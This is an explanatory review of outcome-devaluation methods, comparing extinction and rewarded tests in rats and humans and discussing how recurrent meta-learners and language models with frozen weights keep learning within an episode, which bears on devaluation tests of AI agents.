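# Extinction tests and rewarded tests of goal-directed behaviour in agents that learn within an episode

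## Outcome devaluation and the two ways to test it

Outcome devaluation is a procedure from experimental psychology that tests whether an agent performs an action for the sake of its outcome. An experimenter teaches an animal, a person or a computer program that an action earns a reward, then makes the reward worthless and observes whether the action declines. Adams and Dickinson published early experiments using this procedure in 1981. In *Predictive representations*, Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues (2024) count these experiments among the key findings behind the view that the brain has one system for pursuing goals and another for habits. In *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, Schulz and Scheuber (2026) propose using the procedure on AI agents to study compulsive behaviour.

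Outcome devaluation tests whether an agent that has learned to collect something useful pursues it for what it leads to or pursues it regardless. The agent's behaviour during training does not settle this. If every key opens a door, an agent that picks up keys in order to open doors behaves exactly like an agent that picks up every key it finds.

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) uses the usual terms for this distinction, calling a means to an end an instrumental goal and an end in itself a terminal goal. The paper concerns AI systems that learn a person's goals by observing the person's choices, and it points out that common methods for doing so confuse the two. It gives a simple example in which this confusion leads to highly undesirable outcomes, even though one might expect a system that values people's instrumental goals to complete tasks much as people do.

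In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), an agent moves through a grid in which a locked door blocks the way to the goal, and it fetches the key and reaches the goal every time. When the door is removed, the key has no use, but the agent still picks it up in 17% of runs. This figure is hard to interpret because the agent collects the key automatically on reaching its square, so it may have picked up some keys only because they were on its route. Outcome devaluation allows a cleaner test by comparing an action whose outcome has lost its value with an equally practised action whose outcome has kept its value.

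### Train, devalue, test

Suppose an agent has two actions. Action A earns red tokens, action B earns blue tokens, and each token is worth one point. The agent first practises both actions equally until it performs each readily.

The experimenter then makes red tokens worthless without changing the value of blue tokens. With rats, the experimenter can let the animal eat its fill of one food before the test, or make it ill after it eats that food. The mice in *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice* had 45 minutes before the test to drink the flavour of liquid food that their lever presses had earned. For an AI agent, Schulz and Scheuber suggest either setting the outcome's reward to zero in a separate phase without telling the agent, or telling the agent that the outcome is now worthless.

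Whatever the method, the agent must not perform action A while the outcome is being devalued. *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action*, a review of such experiments, treats this as their critical feature. If the agent performed A and received a worthless token, a later decline in A might reflect only that bad experience.

Finally, the experimenter offers both actions again and counts how often the agent performs each. An action is goal-directed if the agent chooses it because of what it expects the action to bring and what that is worth now. An action is habitual if the agent performs it in response to the situation where it earned rewards, whatever the outcome is worth now. Balleine, in *Corticostriatal Intrusions*, says that consequences determine a goal-directed action and antecedents determine a habit. So a goal-directed agent stops performing A and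 continues with B, while a habitual agent continues with both.

Action B is a control. A tired or confused agent, or one that has lost interest in tokens generally, would do less of everything, so only a decline in A relative to B is evidence that the agent knows about red tokens in particular. Klossek, Yu and Dickinson (2011), in *Choice and goal-directed behavior in preschool children*, used almost exactly this design with three- and four-year-olds. Each of two actions played clips from a different cartoon. The experimenters devalued one cartoon by showing it to the children without requiring any action, and then offered both actions without playing any clips.

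A devaluation can also fail. If red tokens still have some worth to an agent, it has good reason to keep performing A, and *The evaluation of devaluation* warns that experimenters then mistake goal-directed actions for habits. The usual safeguard is a consumption test, which offers the outcomes for free. In *Model-based learning protects against forming habits*, Gillan, Otto and colleagues (2015) made one of two coin colours worthless to people playing an online game, then gave them four seconds to collect whatever they liked from a display of ten gold and ten silver coins. A consumption test also helps show whether an agent treats red tokens as a means or an end. An agent that has come to treat them as an end will take free ones, while one that leaves free red tokens but still performs A seems much more likely to be acting from habit.

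Persistence after devaluation is weaker evidence of habit than decline is of goal-directed control. Turner and Balleine (2023), in *Stimulus control of habits*, object that calling an action habitual because devaluation had no effect treats a null result as positive evidence, and that a confused animal would produce the same result. Gillan and colleagues add that persistence cannot show whether the habit is strong or goal-directed control is weak.

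### The two things a goal-directed agent has to know

To drop action A at test, the agent must know both that A brings red tokens and that red tokens are now worthless. It needs the first fact to single out A and the second to have a reason to stop. Because it has never performed A and received a worthless token, it can only reach the right choice by combining the two facts. Balleine describes goal-directed control in these terms, as the ability to integrate the link between action and outcome with the outcome's altered value.

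Shea, Krug and Tobler (2008), in *Conceptual representations in goal-directed decision making*, give a slightly longer list of conditions, taken from Dickinson and Balleine. The agent should represent the outcome while it acts, its behaviour should rest on knowledge of how actions cause outcomes, and its choices should follow the outcomes' value. They treat devaluation as evidence for the first and third conditions. For causal knowledge they use other evidence, such as rats that explore a maze without reward, later find food in it, and run straight to the food on the next occasion. Balleine describes another test of causal knowledge, called contingency degradation. The experimenter delivers the outcome more and more often when the agent has not acted, until acting makes no difference to the chance of getting it. An agent that is sensitive to the causal link should then stop acting.

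Reinforcement learning, the theory of how agents can learn from reward, offers an account of what goes on inside each sort of agent. The version most relevant here comes from Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005), in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*. In model-free learning, the agent keeps a single number for each action and adjusts it according to the rewards that follow, with no record of which outcome the action brings. For action A the adjustment is

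*Q*(A) ← *Q*(A) + *η* (*r* − *Q*(A))

where *Q*(A) is the stored value, *r* is the reward that has just followed, and *η*, a number between 0 and 1, sets how far one experience moves the value. (The general rule also has a term for rewards further in the future, which drops out when each action ends the round.) After long training *Q*(A) and *Q*(B) both stand near 1. Nothing in either number says "red" or "blue". When red tokens lose their worth *Q*(A) stays where it was, because the agent has not performed A since, and so the agent has no reason to prefer B. Daw and colleagues describe such stored values as "divorced from the outcomes themselves".

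Model-based choice calculates an action's value at the moment of choosing, from knowledge of where the action leads. A leads to a red token and red tokens are worth nothing, so A is worth nothing. B leads to a blue token, so B is worth one point. If the tokens' worth changes, the calculated values change at once. But the calculation takes more time and memory, and errors accumulate in long sequences of actions. Daw and colleagues therefore think it makes sense for a brain to have both methods and to rely on whichever is more certain in each case.

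"Goal-directed" describes behaviour, while "model-based" describes a computation that could produce it. Carvalho and colleagues discuss a method that can produce such behaviour without planning, the successor representation, which stores a prediction of the situations that tend to follow the present one. The agent combines this prediction with what those situations are worth now, so it can adapt when an outcome loses value. It makes errors when the routes to the outcomes change. It can also overlook a previously unrewarding situation that suddenly becomes rewarding, because an agent that had learned to avoid that situation has little or no stored prediction of reaching it. In the token task, each action leads to its token in one step, so a stored prediction and a freshly calculated one give the same choice. An agent that stops choosing A has therefore used knowledge of A's outcome but may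 not have planned.

### Whether the actions should still pay

The experimenter still has to decide what happens at test when the agent performs an action. In a rewarded test the actions go on producing their outcomes, including the devalued one: A yields worthless red tokens and B yields good blue ones. In an extinction test both actions are available and neither produces anything. ("Extinction" is the conditioning researchers' word for withholding the reward that an action used to earn.)

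Delivering the outcomes lets a habitual agent change its preference by learning during the test. Suppose a model-free agent enters a rewarded test with both stored values at 1 and *η* at 0.1. It performs A, gets a token worth nothing, and *Q*(A) drops to 0.9. After ten such tokens, *Q*(A) is about 0.35, while *Q*(B) is still 1. By then the agent will favour B, and its record for the session may look like that of a goal-directed agent, although it learned only that A no longer earns reward and never knew that A brings red tokens. This is relearning, a decline in an action caused by meeting the devalued outcome after performing that action during the test.

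Shea and colleagues similarly describe the habit system as selecting the old action until it has had considerable experience of failing to obtain reward. In animals, the devalued outcome may be unpleasant, which discourages the action more strongly than a missing reward would. *Accelerated habit formation following amphetamine exposure* reports that rats ignored the devaluation in extinction but pressed the lever less once it again delivered a food they associated with nausea. The paper interprets this decrease as the result of direct punishment of a habit.

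An extinction test withholds the red tokens. The standard reason, given by Daw and colleagues, is to prevent new learning about the value of the outcome. The agent can still learn that its actions are no longer rewarded, but this applies to both A and B. If a model-free agent tries both about equally often, *Q*(A) and *Q*(B) will fall together without a gap opening between them. If the agent still prefers B, the basis for that preference must come from before the test. *A thalamocortical circuit for updating action-outcome associations* relies on this argument. Both actions were available and unrewarded, so the rats had to use what they already knew about the actions' outcomes and their value.

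Extinction tests tend to be short because an agent eventually stops responding when it gets no reward. The rats in that experiment had a ten-minute test, and one of the human experiments in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* used nine trials. Rewarded tests are also useful, mainly for checking that the devaluation worked. Turner and Balleine gave the same rats a rewarded test after the extinction test for this purpose.

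Experiments with people can instead use a hidden-outcome test, in which the experimenter leads the agent to believe that its actions still earn outcomes but does not let it see them. In one example, the coin game of Gillan and colleagues, each choice cost one cent, a coin was worth 25 cents, and players knew that their coins went into containers of limited size. After 200 trials the experimenters announced that the game would continue as before, except that players would no longer see the results of their choices. Four trials later they announced that one container was full, so further coins of that colour would add nothing to a player's pay. A goal-directed player should then sit out the rounds for that colour and save the cent. The four trials in between let players get used to the missing feedback, so that its effect would not be confused with that of the devaluation.

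*Neural substrates of parallel devaluation-sensitive and devaluation-insensitive Pavlovian learning in humans* measured learned responses to signals for food, and hid the outcome more literally. During the test, the experimenters used two black patches to cover the parts of the screen where food deliveries had appeared, and told participants to assume that the deliveries were continuing underneath. This was meant to prevent the sight of the outcome from affecting the responses, and to keep the responses from dying out, as they might if participants believed that the food had stopped.

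Schulz and Scheuber apply the same reasoning to AI agents and specify a test without feedback "so that testing teaches the agent nothing". That reasoning assumes an agent learns little during the test, but some artificial agents learn from a single outcome.

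## What extinction and rewarded tests have shown in animals and people

Animals can also learn during a rewarded test, and this can change the result. Turner and Balleine gave an extinction test and a rewarded test to the same rats, which had learned to press two levers, and found that devaluing a food changed what the rats did in one test but not in the other.

### Opposite results from the same rats

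In their first experiment, twenty hungry rats worked in a chamber where both levers were always within reach. Two signals, each lasting two minutes, showed which lever would deliver sugar pellets. One was a steady light with noise, and the other was a flashing light with rapid clicks. For a given rat, each signal always went with the same lever. Pressing that lever produced pellets about every 15 seconds in the first three sessions and about every 30 seconds in the next three. Pressing the other lever produced nothing, and neither lever produced pellets between signals.

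Most experiments with two actions use a different food for each. Turner and Balleine used one food for both because they wanted to produce habits, and in several earlier experiments a second action with its own food had been enough to keep rats goal-directed. With only one food, they could not compare a devalued action with one that still earned something good, as in the token example, so they compared two groups of ten rats. On three days every rat could eat pellets freely for half an hour. One group then received an injection of lithium chloride, which causes nausea, and the other an injection of harmless salt solution. By the third day the first group was eating far fewer pellets.

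The extinction test presented each signal four times without pellets. Both groups pressed the correct lever much more than the wrong one, so they knew which lever went with which signal. But the rats with an aversion to the pellets pressed about as much as the control rats. Their pressing did not reflect the pellets' new value, so by the usual standard it was habitual.

The rats then had a rewarded test with the same signals, in which pressing the correct lever could earn a pellet every 15 seconds. This time the rats with the aversion pressed much less than the control rats. They still favoured the correct lever, but by only about half the margin, and they ate fewer of the pellets they earned.

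Turner and Balleine split this session into blocks to see when the difference appeared. The groups differed in every block except the first, before any pellet had arrived (*p* = .79). So the rats with the aversion began the rewarded test pressing like the control rats, and pressed less only after pellets started to arrive. The groups already differed during the first signal, when a rat could earn at most eight pellets. An experimenter who saw only the session totals would probably have called the rats with the aversion goal-directed. The first block was a gap between signals, when rats press less anyway, so a small difference there would be hard to detect. But the groups had also pressed alike during the signals of the extinction test, which also suggests that the aversion did not reduce pressing until pellets arrived.

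In a second experiment, the same rats gave different results on their two levers. For the last three training sessions, one signal led to reward on only half of its presentations, while the other still did every time. Turner and Balleine expected the unreliable signal to bring back goal-directed control, and in the extinction test, rats with the aversion did press less than control rats during the unreliable signal but not during the reliable one. In the rewarded test they pressed less during both, so that test did not show the difference between the two actions.

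Turner and Balleine also raise a possible objection to calling the pressing habitual. The illness may have spoiled the taste of the pellets, while the rats pressed for another property, such as the pellets' ability to relieve hunger. If so, the rats may have been pursuing a goal that the devaluation did not affect. The second experiment makes this less likely, because both levers earned the same pellets and only one showed the effect, but it does not rule it out.

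### How the early experiments used both tests

This pattern appeared when the procedure was first used. Nelson (2006), in *Behavioural and Neurochemical Analysis of Stimulus-Response Habits in Rats*, describes a 1980 paper in which Adams trained rats to press a lever for sugar pellets over five days. Every press earned a pellet in the first session, and a pellet became available about once a minute in the four half-hour sessions that followed. Adams then made the pellets unappealing by pairing them with lithium chloride. In an extinction test, these rats pressed as much as control rats.

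That result alone could have meant that the rats had never developed an aversion to the pellets. Adams therefore ran a rewarded test, which researchers often call a reacquisition test. Once the lever produced pellets again, the rats with the aversion pressed less than the control rats. The devaluation had worked, so Nelson interprets the pressing in extinction as habitual and mentions the amount of training as a possible reason.

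An extinction test can separate two old theories of how animals learn from reward, but a rewarded test cannot. As Nelson explains, most early theories held that a reward strengthens the link between a situation and a response, without the animal learning what the response brings. Edward Thorndike's "law of effect" of 1911 is the best-known version. Others, notably Edward Tolman, held that animals expect particular outcomes and act to get them. Both theories predict that a rat will press less in a rewarded test with a food it has come to dislike, either because the food no longer strengthens the response (Thorndike) or because the rat no longer wants the food it expects (Tolman). The extinction test separates the theories because the rat gets no food and has to rely on what it already knows.

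A year later, the extinction test supported Tolman's view. In *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, Adams and Dickinson (1981) let hungry rats earn one food by pressing a lever and gave them a second food regardless of what they did. One group then acquired an aversion to the earned food and the other to the free food. In extinction, the rats that disliked the earned food pressed less than those that disliked the free food. Since both groups had acquired an aversion, the rats must have learned which food pressing produced.

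In the first of their two experiments, Adams and Dickinson gave the rats the two foods on separate days. In the second, they strictly alternated the foods within each session, so the rats could not have linked one food to a different kind of day, and the result was the same. They then used reacquisition tests to check that the two aversions were about equally strong, because a stronger aversion alone could have made the first group press less.

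The experiments of 1980 and 1981 seemed to conflict, and *Variations in the Sensitivity of Instrumental Responding to Reinforcer Devaluation* (Adams, 1982) offered a way to reconcile them. Devaluation reduced pressing in extinction after limited training but not after extended training. This became the standard evidence that practice turns goal-directed actions into habits. It also influenced the design of later experiments. *Accelerated habit formation following amphetamine exposure* cites Adams for the view that the number of rewards matters more than the number of presses. Its training sessions therefore ended after a fixed number of rewards, so that rats that pressed slowly under a drug still earned the same 120 as the rest.

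The effect of training is sometimes more complicated. In *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning* (2017), Iguchi, Lin and colleagues tested rats after 2, 8, 16 and 31 daily sessions in which a food pellet became available about once a minute. Before each test, a rat could eat for an hour from either the food it had worked for or ordinary laboratory chow. In extinction, only the rats with 16 sessions pressed less after filling up on the food they had worked for. The usual account of habits fits the lack of an effect after 31 sessions, but not after two or eight.

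Iguchi and colleagues then let the rats choose between the trained lever and one that had never delivered food. After two sessions of training, the rats did not reliably prefer the trained lever, while after 31 they pressed it almost exclusively. The rats with two sessions are therefore unlikely to have had a strong habit of pressing it, and Iguchi and colleagues suggest that they were still exploring. After filling up on the food they had worked for, rats with 2, 8 and 16 sessions pressed about equally. The groups differed after eating chow instead, when the rats with 16 sessions pressed most. So the less trained rats showed no devaluation effect because they pressed little for food they still wanted. Iguchi and colleagues caution that their strain of rat may learn slowly, and that most comparable experiments had devalued food through illness.

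### Remembering a value and meeting it again

In an extinction test, an animal also has to remember that the food has lost its value, because it can't taste the food and find out again as it can in a rewarded test.

Balleine and Dickinson (2000), in *The effect of lesions of the insular cortex on instrumental conditioning*, separated these two abilities by damaging rats' insular cortex, a part of the brain that deals with taste. The damaged rats learned normally to press a lever and pull a chain for food pellets or a sweetish starch solution. The rats then ate their fill of one outcome. In extinction, this affected the damaged rats' choices less than those of healthy rats. When the actions produced their outcomes, the damaged rats no longer showed this deficit.

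A second experiment found no evidence that the damaged rats had failed to learn which action brought which food. A third changed the food's value by changing how hungry the rats were. Rats that have worked for a food while hungry can learn, by eating it when they are not hungry, that it is worth less to them in that state. The damaged rats had this experience too, but it did not influence their later actions. Again, the deficit appeared only in extinction. Balleine and Dickinson conclude that this part of the brain helps to store a food's taste in memory, along with the value the animal has assigned to that food.

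This gives a second explanation for an animal that ignores devaluation in extinction but responds to it in a rewarded test. Suppose an agent knows that action A brings red tokens but has forgotten that red tokens are now worthless. In extinction it chooses A as readily as B. In a rewarded test it performs A, receives a red token, and is reminded that it is worthless. The agent can then stop choosing A at once, because it knows what A brings. A habitual agent may make similar choices, but it does so by lowering its stored value for A, not by relearning what the token is worth.

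Other behaviour during the extinction test can help to tell the two apart. In *Accelerated habit formation following amphetamine exposure*, a week of amphetamine injections before training led rats to ignore devaluation when pressing the lever in extinction. However, they also made fewer visits to the food tray in the same test, which showed that they had not forgotten that the food had made them ill. In the first experiment, rats with the aversion visited the tray at 39% of their training rate, compared with 109% for rats without it, and this difference did not depend on whether their lever pressing was habitual. Turner and Balleine's second experiment supports a similar argument. Rats that had forgotten the pellets' new value should have ignored it during both signals, but these rats ignored it during only one.

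An animal can also remember a food's value but lose track of which action produces it. In *A thalamocortical circuit for updating action-outcome associations*, rats first learned that one lever earned grain pellets and the other sugar pellets. The experimenters then swapped the outcomes for five sessions. Some of the rats had brain damage that disconnected part of the frontal cortex from a small region of the thalamus. Before the swap, these rats passed the extinction test by choosing the lever whose food they had not just filled up on. After the swap, they pressed both levers about equally. When both foods were freely available, though, the rats still ate much less of the one they had filled up on.

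These rats knew what each food was worth. They had not simply kept their original knowledge of the levers, because then they would have preferred the wrong one. The paper suggests that they could no longer keep the old and new pairings apart, or had not finished learning the new ones. Either way, their failure in the extinction test had little to do with habit.

### When the devalued outcome changes little

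Receiving a devalued outcome does not always reduce the action that produces it. In Experiment II of a 1983 paper by Dickinson, Nicholas and Adams, one group of rats trained on an interval schedule, in which the first press after some time has passed earns a reward. When presses at test delivered the devalued food, these rats did not press significantly less than they would have in extinction.

This result is compatible with Turner and Balleine's because the two rest on different comparisons. Turner and Balleine compared rats earning pellets they disliked with rats earning pellets they liked, and the liked pellets helped keep the second group pressing. The 1983 study compared delivering a disliked food with delivering nothing. A simple model-free learner treats both as a reward of zero, so the food would lower the action's stored value more than nothing would only if it were bad enough to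 punish the action. The 1983 result therefore gives no sign that the food punished pressing, but it leaves open whether relearning would have appeared in a comparison with rats earning good food. Because it is a null result, it also cannot show that the devalued food had no effect.

A clearer exception comes from *Accelerated habit formation following amphetamine exposure*, which did compare rats earning good and bad outcomes. Before each training session, some of its amphetamine-treated rats also received eticlopride, a drug that blocks one type of dopamine receptor. All the rats took the tests without drugs. In the rewarded test, the eticlopride rats with an aversion to their flavoured drink pressed as often as those without one, even though pressing again produced the drink. Amphetamine-treated rats given salt solution instead did cut back.

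The devaluation had worked in the eticlopride rats. When they could drink freely for 15 minutes, those with the aversion drank 4.2 ml on average, compared with 7.0 ml for those without. The rats with the aversion also visited the tray less often during the rewarded test. Rarely tasting what they had earned probably does not explain why they kept pressing, because the rats that did cut back also avoided the tray. The paper describes the persistent pressing as compulsive. Eticlopride alone did not produce it, since rats that had received the drug without earlier amphetamine pressed less in the rewarded test, as usual.

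Relearning during a rewarded test is therefore possible but not guaranteed. Its speed depends on the animal and on how often the test delivers outcomes. Turner and Balleine's test could deliver up to four pellets a minute while a signal was on. The rewarded test in the amphetamine experiments made a reward available about every 30 seconds, or around 30 times in 15 minutes. A researcher cannot assume that one or two outcomes will leave a habit unchanged, or that a whole session will change it.

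### Rewarded tests as a check on devaluation

In most of these experiments, researchers ran a rewarded test mainly to confirm the devaluation, as Adams did in 1980. A rewarded test used for this purpose has to come after the extinction test. If an animal has already pressed the lever and received the devalued food, a preference it later shows in extinction may be due to what it learned from that experience. In the amphetamine experiments, the rewarded test came a day after the extinction test, so it could not have affected the extinction result.

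Goal-directed subjects should respond to devaluation in both tests, and recent studies have found this in rats and people. In one experiment in *Effect of the reinforcement rate on goal-directed and habitual choices*, devaluation lowered rats' responding in extinction and again in reacquisition. It explained roughly 34% of the variation in responding in reacquisition and 10% in extinction, though the two tests used somewhat different measures. The larger effect in reacquisition fits the idea that rats can add what they learn during a rewarded test to what they already know, so the size of the effect in that test is a poor guide to how goal-directed they were beforehand. *Relating goal-directed behaviour to grazing in persons with obesity* reports that, in both tests, people shifted their presses towards the outcome that had kept its value, and the groups did not differ.

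As a check on devaluation, the rewarded test has two limits. It shows that the animal dislikes the food when it meets it, but not that the animal remembered this during the earlier extinction test. Balleine and Dickinson's damaged rats would have passed the check, even though a poor memory for value was the likely cause of their poor performance in extinction. The check can also miss a successful devaluation, as it did with the eticlopride rats, which had acquired an aversion that the rewarded test didn't show.

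A consumption test avoids the second problem because the animal does not have to perform the trained action. In *A thalamocortical circuit for updating action-outcome associations*, the rats went straight from the extinction test to a cage with 10 grams of each food, and the experimenters measured how much they ate in ten minutes. Turner and Balleine obtained similar information during the rewarded test by counting the pellets each rat earned but did not eat.

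### Test length and tests with people

Extinction tests with rodents usually last between three and ten minutes. Iguchi and colleagues used three minutes. The amphetamine experiments used ten, as did *Food Restriction Level and Reinforcement Schedule Differentially Influence Behavior*, a study of mice working for sugar solution. Turner and Balleine's test was longer, at around half an hour including the gaps between signals. Their rats pressed most in the first block, then at a steady rate for the rest of the session. They slowed down in the second minute of each signal but started again when the next one came on.

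Many of these experiments test each animal twice, once after devaluing the food it worked for and once after giving it something else. The mice, for example, ate either the sugar solution or ordinary chow for an hour before each test. Half of them had the sugar first and half had the chow first. This matters because the first test is itself an experience of unrewarded pressing and could reduce pressing in the second. Mixing the orders spreads that effect over both conditions. The study then gave each mouse a score,

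devaluation index = *R*(valued) / (*R*(valued) + *R*(devalued))

where each *R* is the rate of pressing in one of the tests. A mouse that pressed equally in both would score 0.5, and one that stopped completely after filling up on sugar would score 1.

Tests with people can be much shorter. In the first experiment of *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, 74 students learned to avoid mild electric shocks to their wrists. When a white shape appeared on the left of a screen, the student had to press a left foot pedal within three quarters of a second to avoid a shock to the left wrist. A shape on the right required the right pedal, and a shape in the centre meant no shock was coming. One group practised each signal twice and the other 33 times.

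The experimenters then devalued one of the outcomes by disconnecting the electrodes on one wrist. They told the students that this wrist would receive no more shocks and that their only task was to avoid shocks to the other. The test had nine trials, three for each position of the shape. Neither wrist received any shocks during the test, but the students did not know this. A goal-directed student should have ignored the signal for the disconnected wrist and kept responding to the signal for the other one.

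An extinction test is easier to hide when the subject is avoiding shocks than when it is earning food. A rat that presses a lever and gets no pellet can notice that something has changed, but a student who presses the pedal in time expects no shock and gets none, as in training. Only a student who failed to press in time for the connected wrist could have found out that the shocks had stopped. Students who responded as instructed therefore had no new evidence about either the shocks or their own actions. However, the test was short and measured habit only coarsely, because each student had just three chances to press for the disconnected wrist.

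The longer practice did not make the students more habitual. The same paper reports four more failed attempts to produce habits through long training. One used a loud noise instead of the shocks, and another used a different computer task. The last two tried to repeat an experiment by Tricomi and colleagues (2009), in which people who trained for three days adjusted less to devaluation than people who trained for one. The effect of training that Adams found in rats in 1982 has therefore been hard to reproduce in people. The paper concludes that these tests may not detect the effect of practice in humans. It adds that people with compulsive disorders may fail them because their goal-directed control is weak.

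## How agents with frozen weights go on learning

Researchers usually freeze a neural network before they test it, meaning that they stop adjusting its weights, the numbers that set how strongly its units influence one another. Since training consists of adjusting weights, freezing can prevent an agent from learning anything from a test, even a rewarded one. This happens to the model-free agent in the token example. Everything it has learned is in *Q*(A) and *Q*(B), so if the experimenter freezes those two numbers, the agent can receive a hundred worthless red tokens and still choose A.

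An agent with a memory can go on learning from outcomes after its weights are frozen. It can keep a record of recent events in its activations, or in text that it reads before each choice, and act differently because of that record. A test in which a frozen agent still receives tokens as rewards is therefore a rewarded test, and the agent can relearn during it.

### Training a network to learn

In *Learning to Reinforcement Learn* (2016), Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues built agents that learn in this way. They used recurrent networks, in which the units' activity at one step feeds into their activity at the next. This activity, called the hidden state, serves as a memory.

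At the start of each training episode, the experimenters drew a new task from a family of related tasks and reset the hidden state, so that the network kept no memory of the previous task. At every step, the network received the current observation, its last action and the reward that had followed, then chose its next action. A standard model-free algorithm gradually adjusted the weights to increase the total reward over all steps and episodes. After training, the experimenters froze the weights and gave the network new tasks.

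Suppose each task is a choice between two slot machines, and the better machine changes between episodes. A network with a fixed preference for one machine will do no better than chance. To earn more, a network has to use the rewards in each episode to find the better machine. Training therefore shapes the weights until the network's activity carries out its own learning procedure. A network trained in this way is called a recurrent meta-learner.

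Its choice at step *t* depends on the whole history of the episode:

*a*ₜ ~ *π*( · | *H*ₜ ; *θ*), where *H*ₜ = (*x*₀, *a*₀, *r*₀, …, *x*ₜ₋₁, *a*ₜ₋₁, *r*ₜ₋₁, *x*ₜ)

Here *x* stands for observations, *a* for actions, *r* for rewards and *θ* for the weights, and *π* gives the probability of each action. Freezing the network fixes *θ*, but the history *H*ₜ grows with every step. If the agent performs action A and receives a worthless red token, this is added to the history, and the probability of choosing A again can fall at once. A network without memory chooses from *x*ₜ alone, so with frozen weights its probability of choosing A after a given observation stays the same, however often A has led to a worthless token.

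The formula also shows that an agent might store what it has learned about the tokens in its weights or in its hidden state. If A earned red tokens in every training episode, the weights can store that fact. If the pairing changed between episodes, the agent has to learn it afresh each time and hold it in the hidden state. In that case, resetting the hidden state just before the test erases the knowledge that the test is meant to examine.

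### Evidence that the learning is in the activity

In the first experiment by Wang and colleagues, each machine paid out with a probability that the experimenters drew at random for each episode and kept fixed for its 100 choices. After 20,000 training episodes, they set the training algorithm's learning rate to zero and tested the network on 300 new pairs of machines. It missed less reward than Thompson sampling and UCB, two standard algorithms for such problems, but more than the optimal method. These results are averages over the best five of 100 training configurations, so they don't show how well the method usually performs. Since the weights could not change during testing, the network must have used its memory of each episode to find the better machine.

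The experimenters then removed only the reward input. Performance fell to chance on all the slot-machine tasks, even the easiest, in which one machine paid 90% of the time and the other 10%. One would expect this result whether they trained a new network without the input or removed it from a trained one, because in either case the network would have no information about which machine was better. The learning within an episode therefore depended on information about reward.

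Blanking the reward input may not prevent relearning, because information about reward may also reach the agent in other ways. Wang, Kurth-Nelson and Botvinick noted in a 2018 paper, *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system*, that any signal closely correlated with reward, such as the taste of juice, would work as the input. When they replaced the reward input with a prediction error, the difference between the reward received and the reward expected, the network behaved much as before. In the token task, an agent that sees a red token appear may be able to work out the token's value without a numerical reward input.

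Learning within an episode depends on memory as well as the reward signal. In a navigation experiment that Wang and colleagues discuss, the goal was in a new place in each episode. A recurrent network took about 100 steps to find it the first time and about 30 on later visits in the same episode. A network without recurrent connections, which received only the current image, did not get faster.

### Learning from a single outcome

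A recurrent meta-learner can learn a new task from one outcome. Wang and colleagues showed this with a task that Harry Harlow had given to monkeys in 1949. The monkeys chose between two unfamiliar objects, one of which always covered food. After several choices, Harlow replaced both objects with new ones. At first the monkeys learned each new pair slowly. With enough practice, they needed only one choice to learn which object hid the food, and chose correctly from then on.

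In the version for networks, the agent turned its view towards one of two photographs on a simulated screen. In each episode of up to ten trials, one photograph always earned a reward of 1 and the other a reward of −1, while their positions varied. The test photographs had not appeared in training. From the second trial onwards, a trained agent always chose the rewarded photograph. If its first choice had earned −1, it switched to the other photograph without ever having tried it.

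Not every network learned to do this. With the better of two designs, 43% of training runs reached the highest level of performance, and with the other, 26% did. In the 2018 version of the task, 14 of 50 networks reached that level, and the learning curve Wang and colleagues published is an average over those 14. A researcher therefore cannot tell from a network's design alone how much it will learn from one outcome.

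Another experiment from 2016 shows that a single reward can carry information about several actions. The agent chose five times among eleven machines. One machine paid 5 and nine paid 1. The eleventh paid between 0.1 and 1, and the exact amount indicated which machine paid 5. The other ten paid 1.4 on average, so trying the eleventh first meant accepting a lower immediate reward. The trained network tried it once and then immediately chose the machine that paid 5. The update rule for *Q*(A) could not produce this behaviour, because it uses a reward only to revise the value of the action that earned it.

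### How fast the learning is

Wang and colleagues measured how fast a trained network learned within an episode by fitting a model-free update rule to its choices. They looked for the learning rate, *η* in the token example, that best predicted the network's next choice. The values they found were orders of magnitude larger than the learning rate of 0.00005 that the training algorithm had used to adjust the weights in this simulation.

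The exact ratio of the two rates has little meaning, because one scales small changes to thousands of weights and the other describes how far a single outcome shifts the agent's estimate of an action's value. But the comparison shows that slow training can produce a fast learner. In a similar task from the 2016 paper, the best fixed value of *η* was 0.5, and the network did better than a simple learner using that value. At that rate, two worthless tokens would lower *Q*(A) from 1 to 0.25, further than ten did at the rate of 0.1 in the earlier example.

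The network also adjusted its learning rate to the task. Each test episode in the 2018 simulation had 200 trials. The chances of reward stayed the same for half of the episode, and the better action changed every 25 trials in the other half. The network had no direct signal of which half it was in, but its fitted learning rate was higher when the chances were changing. A higher rate is useful then because old outcomes are a poor guide to new ones. People had shown the same pattern in an earlier experiment by Behrens and colleagues. About 37% of the network's units tracked how changeable the task was.

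The network could adjust its learning rate because its training had included both stable and changeable periods. Wang and colleagues had found a similar adjustment in 2016. When they tested their method on a simple learner with a fixed learning rate, they found no adjustment, so the method is unlikely to have created the effect.

If an agent's earlier tasks often changed without warning, one surprising outcome may be enough to make it learn faster from the next. In a devaluation test, the training phase is usually stable and the devaluation is a sudden change, so an experimenter who measures the agent's learning rate during training may underestimate how quickly it will learn at test.

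### The transcript as a language model's memory

A language model can learn during a test without a hidden state like a recurrent network's, because before each answer it reads its context, which can contain a transcript of everything that has happened so far. In-context learning is a change in the model's behaviour caused by that text, with no change to its weights.

Hayes, Yax and Palminteri (2024), in *Large Language Models are Biased Reinforcement Learners*, used such a transcript to teach four language models about slot machines. After each choice, the experimenters added the outcomes to a written history, which served as the history in the formula above, and included it in the next prompt. In a later phase, the models chose between new combinations of the machines without feedback, and the experimenters left the history unchanged. The models still chose the better machine about 75%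 of the time, so they could use the recorded outcomes without receiving new ones.

Starting a new conversation with an empty context is like resetting a recurrent network's hidden state. But many agents now have memory files, which store notes from one conversation and supply them to the next. If an agent writes down that action A brought only worthless tokens, this information can be available from the start of a new conversation. The agent has then learned from the earlier test, even though its weights are the same and its context looks new.

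### How readily language models change their choices

Early experiments found that language models learned at different speeds from outcomes that were better than expected and outcomes that were worse. Schubert, Jagadish and colleagues (2024), in *In-context learning agents are asymmetric belief updaters*, gave Claude v1.3, a model from 2023, a series of choices between slot machines. They fitted an update rule with two learning rates, which were 0.87 for better-than-expected outcomes and 0.10 for worse ones.

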